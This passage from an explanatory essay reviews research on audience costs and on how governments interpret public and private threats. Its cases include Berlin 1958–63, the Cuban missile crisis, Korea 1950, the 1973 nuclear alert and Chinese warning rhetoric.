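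Historical cases are a poor measure of how much voters punish leaders for backing down from threats, because leaders who expect severe punishment will avoid backing down. Kenneth Schultz made this argument in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001). Suppose half of all leaders who make threats would lose 20 points of public approval by retreating and the other half would lose only 2. If only the second group ever retreats, a historian who studies the retreats will find an average loss of 2 points, even though the average loss risked by all leaders who made threats was 11.

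Michael Tomz avoided this problem in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) by using a hypothetical crisis. He had more than 1,000 American adults read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out. Others read that the president threatened to push the invaders out with American troops but never sent them. In both stories the United States stayed out and the invader succeeded, so any difference in how people judged the president had to come from the threat.

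Of those who read about the empty threat, 49 percent disapproved of how the president had handled the situation, compared with 33 percent of those who read that he had stayed out from the start. Tomz found audience costs across a wide range of conditions, varying the invader's government, motive and military strength, and whether its victory would harm American interests. They were higher when the president had taken action, for example by using force, before backing down. They were especially clear among politically active people, whose opinions a president has more reason to fear. Many of those who disapproved explained that a broken threat damaged the reputation of the country or its president.

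The 16-point difference is large for a change of a few sentences, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute to other differences between the groups. But it measures reactions to a short story about an unnamed president. Nobody in the story defended the retreat, no party rallied behind its leader, and respondents had no other news to distract them. The effect on a real president might be much smaller, or might be as large but last only two weeks.

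In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued that people who disapprove of an empty threat may dislike the retreat or the original threat of war. Tomz's two stories can't separate these reactions, because only the president who retreats has made a threat. Kertzer and Brutger added a version in which the president makes the threat and carries it out.

To illustrate their comparison with invented figures, suppose 30 percent disapprove of a president who stays out, 38 percent disapprove of one who threatens and follows through, and 46 percent disapprove of one who threatens and retreats. Of the 16-point gap between staying out and retreating, 8 points reflect disapproval of belligerence and only the other 8 reflect disapproval of inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger found both kinds of disapproval in their data and concluded that the usual experiments may overestimate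 how much people care about consistency. The mix also depended on who was judging, so a president with dovish supporters faces different incentives from one with hawkish supporters.

Once the president in the invented example has made the threat, he has already lost the 8 points for belligerence and can't recover them by fighting or by retreating. His next decision should depend on the difference between 38 and 46. An observer who counted all 16 points as pressure on the president to keep his word would overestimate that pressure by a factor of two. The penalty for belligerence may still help the adversary, because it gives a president who doesn't intend to fight less reason to threaten at all, much as a sunk cost would.

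If people simply want leaders to keep their word, they should also object when a president promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in. Jack Levy and three colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). People did disapprove, but less than when a president threatened to go in and then stayed out. Breaking one's word therefore explains some of the disapproval of broken threats, but apparently not all of it.

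Presidents can also reduce some of the damage by explaining why they backed down. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that people were considerably more forgiving when the president said that new information had changed his mind. A real president can almost always cite some new information. Kennedy had less opportunity to do so than most, because his September red line concerned a physical object, and by 16 October he had photographs of it. If he had threatened action over something vaguer, such as excessive Soviet influence, he could have said that the latest reports were reassuring.

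These experiments suggest that some people probably do punish leaders for empty threats, and that the penalty probably depends on how clear the threat was, what the leader says afterwards and whether people wanted the threat carried out.

### Do audience costs matter in real crises?

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubted that audience costs mattered much outside surveys. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), they examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence that these costs had an effect. They found a secondary effect in a few cases, where the public was already hawkish.

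They thought that leaders mostly avoid threats that would bind them, because they want to keep their options open. The drafting of Kennedy's statement fits this well: his advisers struck out promises they might regret and settled on saying that grave issues would arise. A defender of Fearon can answer that leaders would hardly take such trouble if unkept promises did them no harm. McNamara's worry about giving Congress leverage was a worry about audience costs, before the term existed. But if the fear of being bound makes leaders speak vaguely, then audience costs are real and still seldom produce the clear, credible threats that Fearon's argument depends on.

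Snyder and Borghard also argued that voters care more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches an earlier speech. A public that opposes a war may be relieved when its leader breaks a promise to fight one. In 2013, Congress was unwilling to authorise the strikes that Obama's red line seemed to call for. And a public that wants action will punish passivity even if the leader never threatened anything, and Robert Kennedy's remark about impeachment can also be read this way. The experiments provide some evidence against this argument. In Tomz's stories, the invader won and American troops stayed at home whether or not the president had made a threat, so people must have been reacting to more than the result. But results are rarely constant in real events, and a large success or disaster could easily outweigh 16 points of disapproval.

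In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers to see whether a democratic government had used public statements to commit itself and whether its opponent had given way because it understood this. He found no crisis in which this mechanism played a crucial part. Opponents judged whether a democracy would fight by other things, such as its interests and military moves, and seldom mentioned that a leader had made it politically impossible for himself to retreat.

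Schultz's point about selection is the obvious reply to studies that look for leaders who were punished for backing down, since the leaders who most fear punishment will never appear in them. It is a weaker reply to Trachtenberg, who looked for the fear itself and for signs that opponents noticed it. Both should leave traces in archives when they matter. Officials may plausibly take some political facts for granted and not write them down, and an adversary may respond to a rival's domestic troubles without a theory of how they work. But a theory that predicts little written evidence is hard to test with documents. Kennedy's tapes provide better support because they record officials discussing the constraint aloud. They show that he felt bound, but not whether Khrushchev knew it.

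If voters make threats credible, threats by democracies should succeed more often than threats by other governments. Earlier statistical studies had seemed to confirm this, but in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showed that the data sets behind those studies contained few successful democratic threats, and few explicit threats of any kind. The data sets also measured success badly, since a dispute could count as a victory for a democracy that had never threatened anyone. Using a new collection of more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, they found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other governments.

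Their result seriously weakens the claim that democracies have a special advantage, but it is weaker evidence against the existence of audience costs. Their collection contains compellent threats, whereas Kennedy's September warning, like most red lines, was meant to deter. Democracies may also make harder demands or threaten more stubborn opponents, so an equal success rate could hide an advantage in credibility. And the comparison depends on the assumption that leaders who don't face competitive elections have little to fear at home, which is often wrong.

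President Trump's warning to Tehran in January 2026 over the killing of protesters shows how hard it is to identify audience costs in a recent case. The United States went to war with Iran later that winter, but by then Trump had other reasons to consider an attack, including Iran's nuclear programme and Netanyahu's lobbying. The warning may also have been meant mainly for the Iranian government and the protesters. The order of events can't establish that the January threat pushed Trump into war. A historian would need evidence like Kennedy's tapes, showing that the president or his advisers treated the threat as a reason to act.

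### Leaders who don't face competitive elections

Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many authoritarian leaders depend on party officials or generals who can remove them, and who may do so if a leader embarrasses the country. She found that such governments could signal resolve about as well as democracies, with exceptions that included personal dictatorships whose leaders had made themselves hard to remove. In her account, a leader's vulnerability makes his threats more credible only if foreigners can see it.

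Protesters can also make it harder for a leader to back down. China's government can usually prevent nationalist protests. It allowed them in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but stopped them in 2001 after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan. Jessica Chen Weiss argued in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) that allowing protests is risky, because a crowd can turn on its own government and becomes harder to disperse as it grows. A government that takes this risk makes it harder for itself to compromise, and can point to the crowd when it tells foreign diplomats so. Beijing remained freer to settle the 2001 dispute because it had prevented protests.

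Speeches are safer for such a government than crowds, and they may even make it easier to back down. Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), one about a hypothetical crisis and one that selectively reminded people of recent events. As in the American experiments, people disapproved when their government made an explicit threat and failed to carry it out. But vague threats that turned out to be empty, which Weiss and Dafoe call bluster, raised public approval of the government.

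A government that wants to avoid a fight may talk tough to satisfy people who would otherwise demand action, so strong language before an angry public is not necessarily a sign of commitment. Foreign observers who hear an alarming but unspecific warning could be hearing a substitute for force. "There will be serious consequences" leaves a government much freer than a promise to shoot down the next aircraft that crosses a stated boundary.

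Chinese leaders also seem to have ways of explaining restraint. Weiss and Dafoe found that people approved more of inaction when the government presented it as patience on the way to future success. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston's *Can China Back Down?* (2018) used another survey experiment, about an imagined crisis. It found that leaders could reduce public disapproval of a retreat by, for example, turning to economic sanctions or accepting United Nations mediation.

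This evidence also comes from surveys, and people in China may hesitate to criticise their government even to a researcher. That caution could lower disapproval in every version of a story, but it is less likely to explain why people judged vague and explicit threats so differently. Bluster is probably not unique to China either. Kennedy's first statement in September 1962 was vague enough to have served the same purpose if his critics had been satisfied with it and the Soviet Union had sent no missiles. Nine days later, when reporters pressed him to say where the line was, he told them that the United States would act.

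## How have governments read each other's public threats?

A threat can make it hard for a leader to back down at home and still fail because the adversary's officials don't notice it or don't believe it. Secret files can show how those officials reacted, but they usually stay closed for decades, and historians who use them tend to study the few threats that turned out to matter. Katagiri and Min (2018) addressed this in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* by collecting more than 18,000 declassified documents on one long crisis and classifying them by computer.

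### Measuring threats over Berlin

The crisis began in November 1958, when Khrushchev issued a largely improvised ultimatum over West Berlin. He issued another in June 1961, and East Germany began building the Berlin Wall that August. In October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other 100 yards apart at a crossing point.

Katagiri and Min's data cover 1958 to 1963. For private Soviet statements, they used 3,977 State Department documents, mainly cables in which American diplomats in Moscow, Bonn and Berlin summarised confidential conversations. For public statements, they used 10,715 broadcasts and press releases that the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, part of the CIA, had recorded and translated. To find out how American leaders interpreted both, they used 3,726 internal White House documents.

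They also compiled a list of hostile acts by searching 14,178 New York Times articles about Berlin for words such as "seize" and "ambush" and reading the 1,601 that contained one. They counted 91 acts. In 81 of them, someone stopped or detained a military convoy or transport, typically at a checkpoint. The other 10 were the building of the Wall, a blockade, the shooting down of a plane and seven nuclear or missile tests.

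Katagiri and Min then measured how much resolve each text conveyed, meaning willingness to use force over Berlin, by counting threats of war and threats to cut off Western access to the city. Most threats were implicit. For example, a broadcast in August 1961 warned that "those who raise their arms against us will be destroyed on their own territory".

They split the documents into passages of about 300 words and classified 1,909 of them by hand, with help from a third coder. The coders agreed on 85 to 91 percent of passages, depending on the collection. A program then used word counts, ignoring word order, to learn which words tended to appear in the threatening passages, and gave every remaining passage a probability between 0 and 1. For the White House documents, this was the probability that officials were expressing concern about Soviet resolve.

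In December 1963, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a complaint that scored high, at 0.887. He said American soldiers had thrown stones and bottles at East German border guards, and warned that such an incident could turn into a clash between armed men. He also promised that his government would not publish the complaint, so it can hardly have been meant for voters or the press.

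Finally, Katagiri and Min compared the collections week by week over about 300 weeks. They asked whether the White House produced more documents expressing concern in weeks with more hostile acts, more private threats or more public ones. Officials who are worried one week are often still worried the next, so the main analysis allowed for the level of concern in the previous seven weeks.

### What moved the White House

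Katagiri and Min found that hostile acts influenced foreign officials most, followed by private statements and then public ones. If leaders make threats credible by risking punishment at home, public threats should impress those officials more than private ones. The figures below come from their April 2018 draft, and the published abstract reports the same ranking.

The table shows how many additional White House documents expressing concern followed from one more act or threat. It counts only threats by senior Soviet officials. One figure in each range comes from a version of the analysis that also accounted for American elections, the change of president and disputes with the Soviet Union elsewhere. This is the lower figure in every row except the bottom one, where it is the higher.

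| One more | Extra documents that week | Extra documents in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.29 to 0.37 |
| Private threat | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Public threat | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

Katagiri and Min found that a private threat by a senior Soviet official increased the number of White House documents expressing concern by roughly half as much as a hostile act did. When they counted private threats by Soviet officials of every rank, each threat had only about a sixth of the effect of an act. All these effects are small, since the White House produced about 2.5 such documents in an average week and it took at least five private threats from senior officials to add one more.

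Public threats had no statistically reliable effect, but the estimate for senior officials is so imprecise that the true effect of their public threats could be as large as the estimated effect of their private ones. Including statements by officials of every rank makes the gap between public and private threats somewhat clearer. So the evidence that acts and private threats mattered is stronger than the evidence that public threats mattered less than private ones.

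Public statements also varied more in how threatening they were. Among senior officials, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.17 for public statements and 0.14 for private ones (variances of 0.029 and 0.019). The difference is modest but too large to attribute to chance. It persisted in the most dangerous months of 1961, when theories of audience costs would predict unusually direct public threats.

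### Why public words counted for little

One of the two reasons Katagiri and Min give is the volume of public statements. The Soviet Union made about 34 a week on Berlin alone, and American leaders had much else to do. The National Security Council explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin in only 13 of 172 meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death in November 1963. Stopped convoys were rarer than speeches and harder to overlook.

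The other reason is that public statements have to serve many audiences. A government may want to frighten an enemy, reassure an ally and encourage its own citizens in the same week, and outsiders hear what it says to each. President Nixon's "silent majority" speech of November 1969 asked Americans to support his policy in Vietnam. North Vietnam's government heard it too, and accused him of using "perfidious tricks" to undermine secret peace talks.

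Leaders sometimes try to tell each other which words to ignore. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev in October 1961 that the public debate between their countries would go on, but that their private letters could be free of it. In May 1972, a day after addressing the Soviet people on television, Nixon told the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in the Kremlin to rely on what he said in private. (Of course, a leader who meant to deceive Brezhnev in private could have said the same.)

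This explanation differs from subversion in Farrell and Gibbons's model, where a threat is uninformative because the leader would make it whether or not she meant to fight. In Katagiri and Min's account, even if every statement were sincere, the reader could still have trouble telling which ones were meant for him. If the problem is the volume of statements, a leader can help by speaking less often or by repeating the important threat in private, but she would still have reason to bluster if her voters reward it.

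Katagiri and Min did not sort the public statements by audience, so the Berlin data can't show how much each reason matters. The greater variance fits their account, but it could also come from the documents themselves. A diplomat's summary of a conversation leaves out the small talk, while a translated broadcast may contain several paragraphs of propaganda. Private statements were also more threatening on average, scoring about 0.46 outside the peak of the crisis, compared with 0.31 for public ones, so part of their influence may have come from what Soviet officials said rather than from the privacy.

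Min, in a summary for the Midwest Political Science Association, applied the findings to President Trump's 2017 Twitter threats against North Korea. He thought fears that the tweets had committed Trump to war were overblown, because Trump was inconsistent and his officials were making more measured statements at the same time. He suggested that American troop deployments and exercises with South Korea had done more for U.S. credibility.

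That is a reasonable guess, but it generalizes from a study of one crisis between two governments. Washington and Moscow had embassies in each other's capitals and years of practice at this sort of diplomacy. North Korea and the United States had no such embassies, so private messages were harder to send and perhaps harder to trust.

The method also infers influence from timing. Suppose Washington announced that it would send more troops to Germany. A Soviet official might protest in private that week, while White House staff wrote a memorandum about how Moscow would respond. The analysis would attribute the memorandum to the protest, although the troop decision had caused both. Katagiri and Min checked whether threats in one week predicted concern in the next, and the results largely held. This makes it less likely that the White House concern came first, but it doesn't rule out a common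 cause.

Finally, the study measures what worried American officials, not whether they were right to worry. In September 1962 Khrushchev told the West German ambassador in Moscow that he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany soon after the American elections, on terms that would make the Western occupation of Berlin impossible. The ambassador believed him and told the Americans, whose cable the program scored at 0.709. Khrushchev may have meant it at the time, but he retreated over Cuba the following month. He never forced the Western powers out of Berlin, so an official who had ignored the private message would have made a better forecast.

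### The Cuban crisis at closer range

Framel (2023) examined much less evidence, but more closely, in *Assessing Credibility*, a master's thesis at Duke University. He used the White House tapes and histories based on Soviet records to trace how Kennedy and Khrushchev responded to each other's signals between 16 and 28 October 1962. He counted military moves as public signals, whereas Katagiri and Min put them in a separate category.

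Framel found that neither leader consistently gave more weight to public or private signals, and that each checked one against the other. They misread public signals most often, and both were more direct in private. Framel's findings agree with Katagiri and Min's that private statements are clearer, but not with their ranking of signals.

The Cuban missile crisis began when Khrushchev misread Kennedy. Kennedy could not understand how, since he thought his September statements had made his position perfectly clear. On 22 October he announced the blockade on television and sent Khrushchev a private letter warning him that he had misjudged American determination. According to Framel, the speech did not change Khrushchev's plans.

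American military preparations affected Khrushchev more. On 26 October he received intelligence that American forces had gone to a higher state of alert and that hospitals were preparing for mass casualties. He concluded that the United States was about to invade Cuba and that Kennedy had fallen under the influence of his more hawkish advisers. He then wrote privately to Kennedy, suggesting that he could remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade. The Berlin study would lead us to expect the preparations to influence him, but they did so partly by convincing him, wrongly, that an invasion was imminent. Kennedy had put off deciding whether to order one.

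The Americans made a similar mistake the next day. Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Some of Kennedy's advisers suspected that Soviet hardliners had forced Khrushchev to change his terms, although later research found that he was in full control. Kennedy asked, "Why wouldn't they say it in private if they were serious?"

Kennedy's question rests on the same idea as Katagiri and Min's argument, but here that idea led to the wrong conclusion, because Khrushchev did care about the missiles in Turkey. After publicly accepting Kennedy's terms, he sent a secret message saying that he expected the White House to keep its promise to remove them. But Kennedy didn't rely entirely on his suspicion. He answered the private letter and sent his brother to discuss the missiles in Turkey with Dobrynin, so he had an offer ready whether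 or not the public demand was serious.

Framel concedes that leaders facing nuclear war might pay attention to every available signal, which they wouldn't do in a milder crisis. One of his examples of misreading is also doubtful. He says Soviet crews were already dismantling their missile sites when they covered them up, but at that stage the crews were still preparing missiles to fire. Kennedy's question about Turkey and Khrushchev's fear of invasion are better evidence.

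### The same threat in front of different readers

In the survey experiment by Yarhi-Milo and colleagues, a public threat made a country look more determined to members of Israel's parliament. This seems to conflict with the Berlin study, but the White House staff in that study first had to pick a threat out from dozens of others. The Israeli politicians read about an imaginary crisis in which the threat was one of a few facts, so they could hardly miss it. The experiment therefore shows how experienced politicians judge a public threat once they have noticed it.

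Katagiri and Min accept that an unmistakably hostile public threat should sometimes carry more weight than the same words in private, but they think such threats are rare. A survey that shows people one clear threat will therefore tend to overestimate the effect of an ordinary speech.

The experiment is valuable because many of its participants had presumably judged real threats. According to *Resolve in international politics* (Kertzer 2019), they were 89 current and former members of the Knesset, 64 percent of whom had served on its Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee. Kertzer reports that they assessed resolve in strikingly similar ways to the ordinary Americans in a related study, who compared countries that differed in such things as military strength, what they had at stake, and whether they had stood firm or backed down before.

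The members differed in how credible they found the signals. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found that these differences depended on the members' general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. A leader who issues a threat therefore can't assume that experienced ministers will all read it the same way. The adversary's response may depend on which ministers take part in the decision, and a change of government can alter how it reads the same threat.

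### Zhou Enlai's warning, October 1950

How a government reads a threat also depends on its opinion of the messenger. In the early hours of 3 October 1950, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. American-led forces had routed the North Korean army and were approaching the 38th parallel, the line that had divided North from South Korea. Zhou said that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the parallel, but not if only South Korean troops did.

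The United States did not recognise Zhou's government and had no embassy in Beijing, so Zhou had to send the warning through other governments. It reached Washington the same day. A few days earlier, Zhou had also said publicly that China would not stand by while imperialists invaded its neighbour.

American officials dismissed both statements. They regarded Panikkar as too sympathetic to Beijing to be a reliable source. President Truman later wrote in his memoirs that the message had looked like an attempt to blackmail the United Nations, which was about to vote on a resolution that would in effect approve an advance into the north. Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought China was probably bluffing. Intelligence analysts reasoned that China had missed its best opportunity to intervene, when the North Koreans were winning.

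American troops crossed the parallel within a week. Chinese forces began entering Korea on 19 October, and their large-scale attack in late November drove the American-led army out of the north. That retreat prompted Truman's alarming answer about the atomic bomb. Hundreds of thousands more people died before the war ended in July 1953, close to the line where it had started.

Truman may have been right that Zhou wanted to influence the vote, which would make the United Nations one of the warning's audiences. But he couldn't tell from this whether China would fight, because a government that is prepared to fight but would rather not has good reason to lobby the United Nations first. Panikkar's sympathies were also a poor reason to ignore him, since he was reporting what Zhou had told him, and Zhou was likely to choose a messenger he got on with.

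The officials had some excuse. China's leaders were still arguing about whether to intervene when Zhou spoke, and they wavered again in the following days over how much air support Stalin would provide. But Washington could have had reason to stop without being sure that China would attack. Suppose that halting at the parallel would have done the United States 10 units of harm and a war with China would have done 100. If halting would have kept China out, it was the better choice as soon as the chance of intervention exceeded 10 percent. Historians disagree about whether it would have kept China out, which makes it harder to say how much harm the misreading did.

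### The nuclear alert of October 1973

During the Berlin crisis, hostile acts influenced the White House more than words did, but an act can be as easy to misread as a speech. In October 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union arranged a ceasefire between Israel and the Arab states that had attacked it. Israel broke the ceasefire and encircled an Egyptian army. On 24 October Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might act alone to enforce the ceasefire if the United States would not help. American intelligence had reported that Soviet forces were on alert and that a Soviet ship carrying radioactive material was in the Mediterranean.

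At 11:41 that night, the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world to DEFCON 3. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and other officials had decided on this at a late meeting that Nixon did not attend. They wanted to deter the Soviet Union from sending troops to Egypt. By the next day, the alert was widely reported in the news.

The American DEFCON 3 alert of October 1973 puzzled the Soviet leadership. Katagiri and Min, citing the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, write that many Soviet leaders concluded Nixon was trying to distract Americans from Watergate, the scandal that would end his presidency, while others didn't grasp how serious the alert was. The suspicion about Watergate had some basis. Four days earlier Nixon had forced the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him, and American reporters also asked Kissinger whether the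 alert had a domestic purpose.

Soviet leaders could see that Nixon would benefit from a crisis, and many thought this explained the alert. The North Vietnamese had made the reverse mistake in 1969, when they took a speech to the American public as a manoeuvre against themselves. The speaker's political situation was plain in both cases but was a poor guide to the intended audience.

Washington misread Moscow too. Brezhnev had no intention of fighting and had assumed the Americans would realize this despite his fierce language. Katagiri and Min use the episode to show how public signals mislead, and they credit private communication with ending it. But Brezhnev had delivered his warning in a private letter to Nixon, so private communication had also helped cause the alarm.

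The Soviet misreading did little harm, largely because of Brezhnev. The Politburo would probably have responded by mobilising more forces if he had not opposed it. He also had no plan to send troops to Egypt, so it mattered little that many of his colleagues missed the warning against doing so. If he had planned to send them, the Politburo might have gone ahead, believing the alert was meant for American voters.

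## Which signs show that a threat is meant in earnest?

American officials dismissed China's warning in 1950, and many Soviet leaders dismissed the American alert in 1973. Both groups had plausible reasons to think the other side might be putting on a show, but a government that meant its threat might have behaved the same way. A sign of seriousness is worth little, however alarming it looks, if a leader threatening only for show would have done the same thing.

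### The test in numbers

CIA analysts once tried a formal version of this test for predicting attacks. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how an analyst judges how likely a new report would be if war were coming, and how likely it would be if war were not coming. The analyst then divides the first figure by the second to get the likelihood ratio.

Zlotnick's example is a report that foreign troops have moved to a border. If such a move is twice as likely when war is coming as when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the report doubles the odds of war. An analyst who had put those odds at 1 to 4, a 20 percent chance, should now put them at 2 to 4, a 33 percent chance.

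For threats, the ratio compares how likely a sign is if the threat is earnest with how likely it is if the threat is for show. A sign with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, and one with a ratio below 1 suggests that the threat is for show. Zlotnick thought it helped to judge one report at a time, because some psychologists had found people better at that than at drawing conclusions from a whole body of evidence.

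### Preparations and private messages

Material preparations are often the best evidence that a threat is meant in earnest, and in the Berlin crisis they worried the White House more than words did. A leader who only wants applause can get it without calling up reservists or moving field hospitals to a border. But an exercise that was already due, or an alert that commanders can cancel the next morning, is weaker evidence because it also suits a leader who is threatening for show.

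In 1969, President Nixon raised the alert level of some nuclear forces. Seitz and Talmadge (2025) explain in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* that he wanted Soviet leaders to think he was desperate enough over Vietnam to start a nuclear war, so that they would push North Vietnam to negotiate. The Soviets eventually noticed the alert but couldn't tell what he wanted, and may have thought he was warning them against a border war with China.

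Who can see the preparations also matters. American satellites could see Israel's in 2012, and Washington was the government Israel most wanted to alarm. Preparations that the threat's intended audience can't see are better evidence, especially if they would be pointless without an attack. Even these may show only that a leader wants to be able to attack.

If a leader repeats a public threat to the adversary's ambassador in private, that is good evidence that the threat isn't just a show for voters. A leader who was only performing for voters would gain nothing with them by repeating it in private, and would risk starting a crisis she didn't want. If she avoids the subject in private, or hints that the ambassador needn't worry, she is probably addressing the threat to her voters.

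A private threat can still be a bluff, because a leader who is trying to bluff the adversary will bluff in private too. A client state trying to frighten its patron may also give most of its warnings in private, as Ehud Barak did when he alarmed American officials while calming the Israeli public. A leader who sends the adversary no private warning may still be in earnest, since the two governments may have no embassies in each other's capitals, or the leader may be planning a surprise attack.

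### The wording and who repeats it

As a rule of thumb, Glenn Kessler, who used to cover diplomacy for The Washington Post, gave prepared statements more weight than off-hand remarks at news conferences. Staff have often discussed a prepared statement carefully, so it is a better guide to government policy. He acknowledged that answers at news conferences can also come from staff discussions, though leaders don't always deliver them correctly.

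Careful drafting helps an observer tell a deliberate threat from an accidental one. It is less useful for telling an earnest threat from one made for show, because leaders can prepare both carefully. Kennedy's advisers drafted his first warning about Cuba with great care, largely because of his critics at home. A leader's off-hand answer can also describe a warning that the government has already decided to give, as Obama's did in 2012.

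Agreement among officials is more informative when they would have to carry out the threat. A defence minister who expects to fight has reason to ask for money and worry about casualties, while an education minister can endorse the threat at no risk. Five ministers reading from the same notes provide only one piece of evidence. Disagreement usually suggests that a threat is not serious. New America, a Washington think tank, argues that conflicting military moves weaken one another as signals, and that observers discount moves that look temporary. But officials may also argue in public because the leader is serious and they want to stop her.

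A precise threshold and consequence make a threat harder to abandon quietly. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, cites survey experiments in which Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that Americans punished leaders for failing to carry out explicit nuclear threats, but not ambiguous ones. A leader who doesn't intend to act therefore has reason to be vague, but many who do intend to act are vague too. A leader who is sure the adversary won't cross the line can also be as precise as she likes. Sorensen explained Kennedy's red line this way.

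### The speaker's situation

A speaker's stakes and military capabilities mostly affect how likely an observer should think she is to mean a threat before she makes it. A leader who would suffer badly if the adversary crossed the line, and who could stop it with little loss, is more likely to be earnest than one who would hardly notice. The political scientist Daryl Press has argued that governments judge resolve mainly by present interests and capabilities, not by past behaviour.

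Outsiders can easily misjudge another country's stakes. According to a 2013 study of Chinese warnings by Godwin and Miller, some people in China regard Taiwan as a core interest for Beijing but a marginal one for Washington, and infer that the United States might not fight for it. If Washington values Taiwan more than they think, they will dismiss an earnest American threat. Capability can also mislead, because even a threat made for show needs to look feasible. A lack of capability is a more useful sign because it can rule out an attack.

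Scholars disagree about how much past conduct matters. In her 2025 essay *The Price of Unpredictability*, Yarhi-Milo reports that she and Alex Weisiger found that countries that had backed down were twice as likely to face later challenges. This suggests that other governments pay attention to past retreats, contrary to Press's argument. It doesn't show that they are right to do so, because a country that backed down once may still fight the next time.

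A reputation for backing down can push a leader to act. Yarhi-Milo writes that President Trump bombed Iran in 2025 partly to dispel the impression that he backed down when confronted. Netanyahu's long record of unfulfilled threats against Iran was also a poor guide to what he would do that year.

An election or a negotiation with an ally gives a leader another reason to make threats. If she talks tough before every election, another tough speech is weak evidence that she is serious. But adversaries may also do something alarming before an election, and she may have to respond. Barak's account of a possible Israeli attack two weeks before the 2012 American election shows that a leader can also choose an awkward date because she means to act.

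Elections can also make leaders cautious about fighting. Chatham House's *Trump, the polls, and the war with Iran* (2026) argues that a second-term president, who cannot run again, is less sensitive to political risk. An observer might therefore take his threats more seriously, because he has less need to impress voters and less to fear from an unpopular war. His party still has elections to win, so he still has some reason to consider how voters will react.

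### How Chinese warnings escalate

*China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) combines several of these signs, ranking Beijing's warnings to its adversaries by the authority of their source and by their wording. It covers the period since 1949, with detailed cases from 1961 to 2004. The table shows how it ranks the sources in the period after Mao. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

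| Authority | Leaders | Official protests | *People's Daily* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| High | Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign ministry statement | Commentator article |
| Lower | Party department head or minister | Foreign ministry spokesman's statement | Observer article |
| Lowest | Provincial party chief or governor | Comment at a foreign ministry briefing | Other semi-official commentary |

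In China's warnings, telling an adversary that it is "playing with fire" is mild. Saying that China cannot "stand idly by" is stronger, and saying that its forbearance has limits is stronger still. Near the top of the scale, Beijing tells the adversary not to complain later that it had no clear warning.

Godwin and Miller give more weight to the source than to the phrase, because minor Chinese publications use the same vocabulary all the time. The Diplomat's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) describes how newspaper editor Hu Xijin wrote in his own paper that China should plan military action against Australia. It was apparently the first public Chinese threat of its kind, but most people dismissed it as bluster. It had little authority on Godwin and Miller's ranking.

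China's dispute with Vietnam in 1978 and 1979 ended with China using force. In July 1978, regional officials protested about border incidents. A vice foreign minister took up the complaints in August and September, and in late October the foreign ministry began protesting in its own name. On 7 November it warned Vietnam not to mistake China's restraint for weakness. Three days later, *People's Daily* published its first editorial on the border, which asked, "How far will you go?" Another editorial on 25 December declared that Vietnam had "gone far enough" and that China "means what it says". Chinese troops invaded northern Vietnam on 17 February 1979.

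Godwin and Miller think the November editorial showed that Beijing was prepared to use force, and that the December one showed it had decided to. They point out that the November editorial followed Vietnam's security treaty with the Soviet Union, and that the December one coincided with Vietnam's full-scale attack on Cambodia. An observer who asked only whether a few border clashes were worth a war would have underestimated what was at stake for China.

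China did not use force after its warnings over Taiwan in 1999. On 9 July, Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, called relations with the mainland "special state-to-state" relations, which Beijing took as a claim to independence. Two days later, Chinese offices responsible for Taiwan told him to stop playing with fire. In August, *People's Daily* revived the "Observer" byline, which it had not used since the 1960s. By September, China's top leader, Jiang Zemin, and senior military figures were promising that the armed forces were ready to defend Chinese sovereignty, and a Hong Kong newspaper controlled by Beijing reported an order to mobilise.

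The warnings dropped sharply after 16 September. By then, President Clinton had assured Jiang that American policy on Taiwan had not changed, and an attempt to seat Taiwan in the United Nations had failed. Godwin and Miller judge these warnings higher-level and clearer than those in any other Chinese crisis since the Cold War.

The 1999 warnings may still have been earnest. Beijing got reassurance from Washington and saw the UN proposal defeated, so it may have had no reason left to carry them out. It may also never have intended to fight. This uncertainty affects every attempt to learn from past threats, because a successful earnest threat and an abandoned bluff can both end without fighting.

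Godwin and Miller report that warnings of this kind preceded four major Chinese uses of force and accompanied at least five crises that ended without war. The pattern suggests that Beijing usually warns before it fights, so an absence of high-level warnings is somewhat reassuring. Their presence is weaker evidence that war is coming. Such warnings show that Beijing takes a dispute seriously, but it also uses them to get its way without fighting and to justify itself to the Chinese public and foreign governments if it does fight.

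Applying the ranking also takes judgement. Godwin and Miller's table places observer articles below commentator articles, but they call the 1999 observer article "highly authoritative". They warn that newspapers introduce and drop formats over time, and that more Chinese institutions now comment on foreign affairs than in Mao's time.

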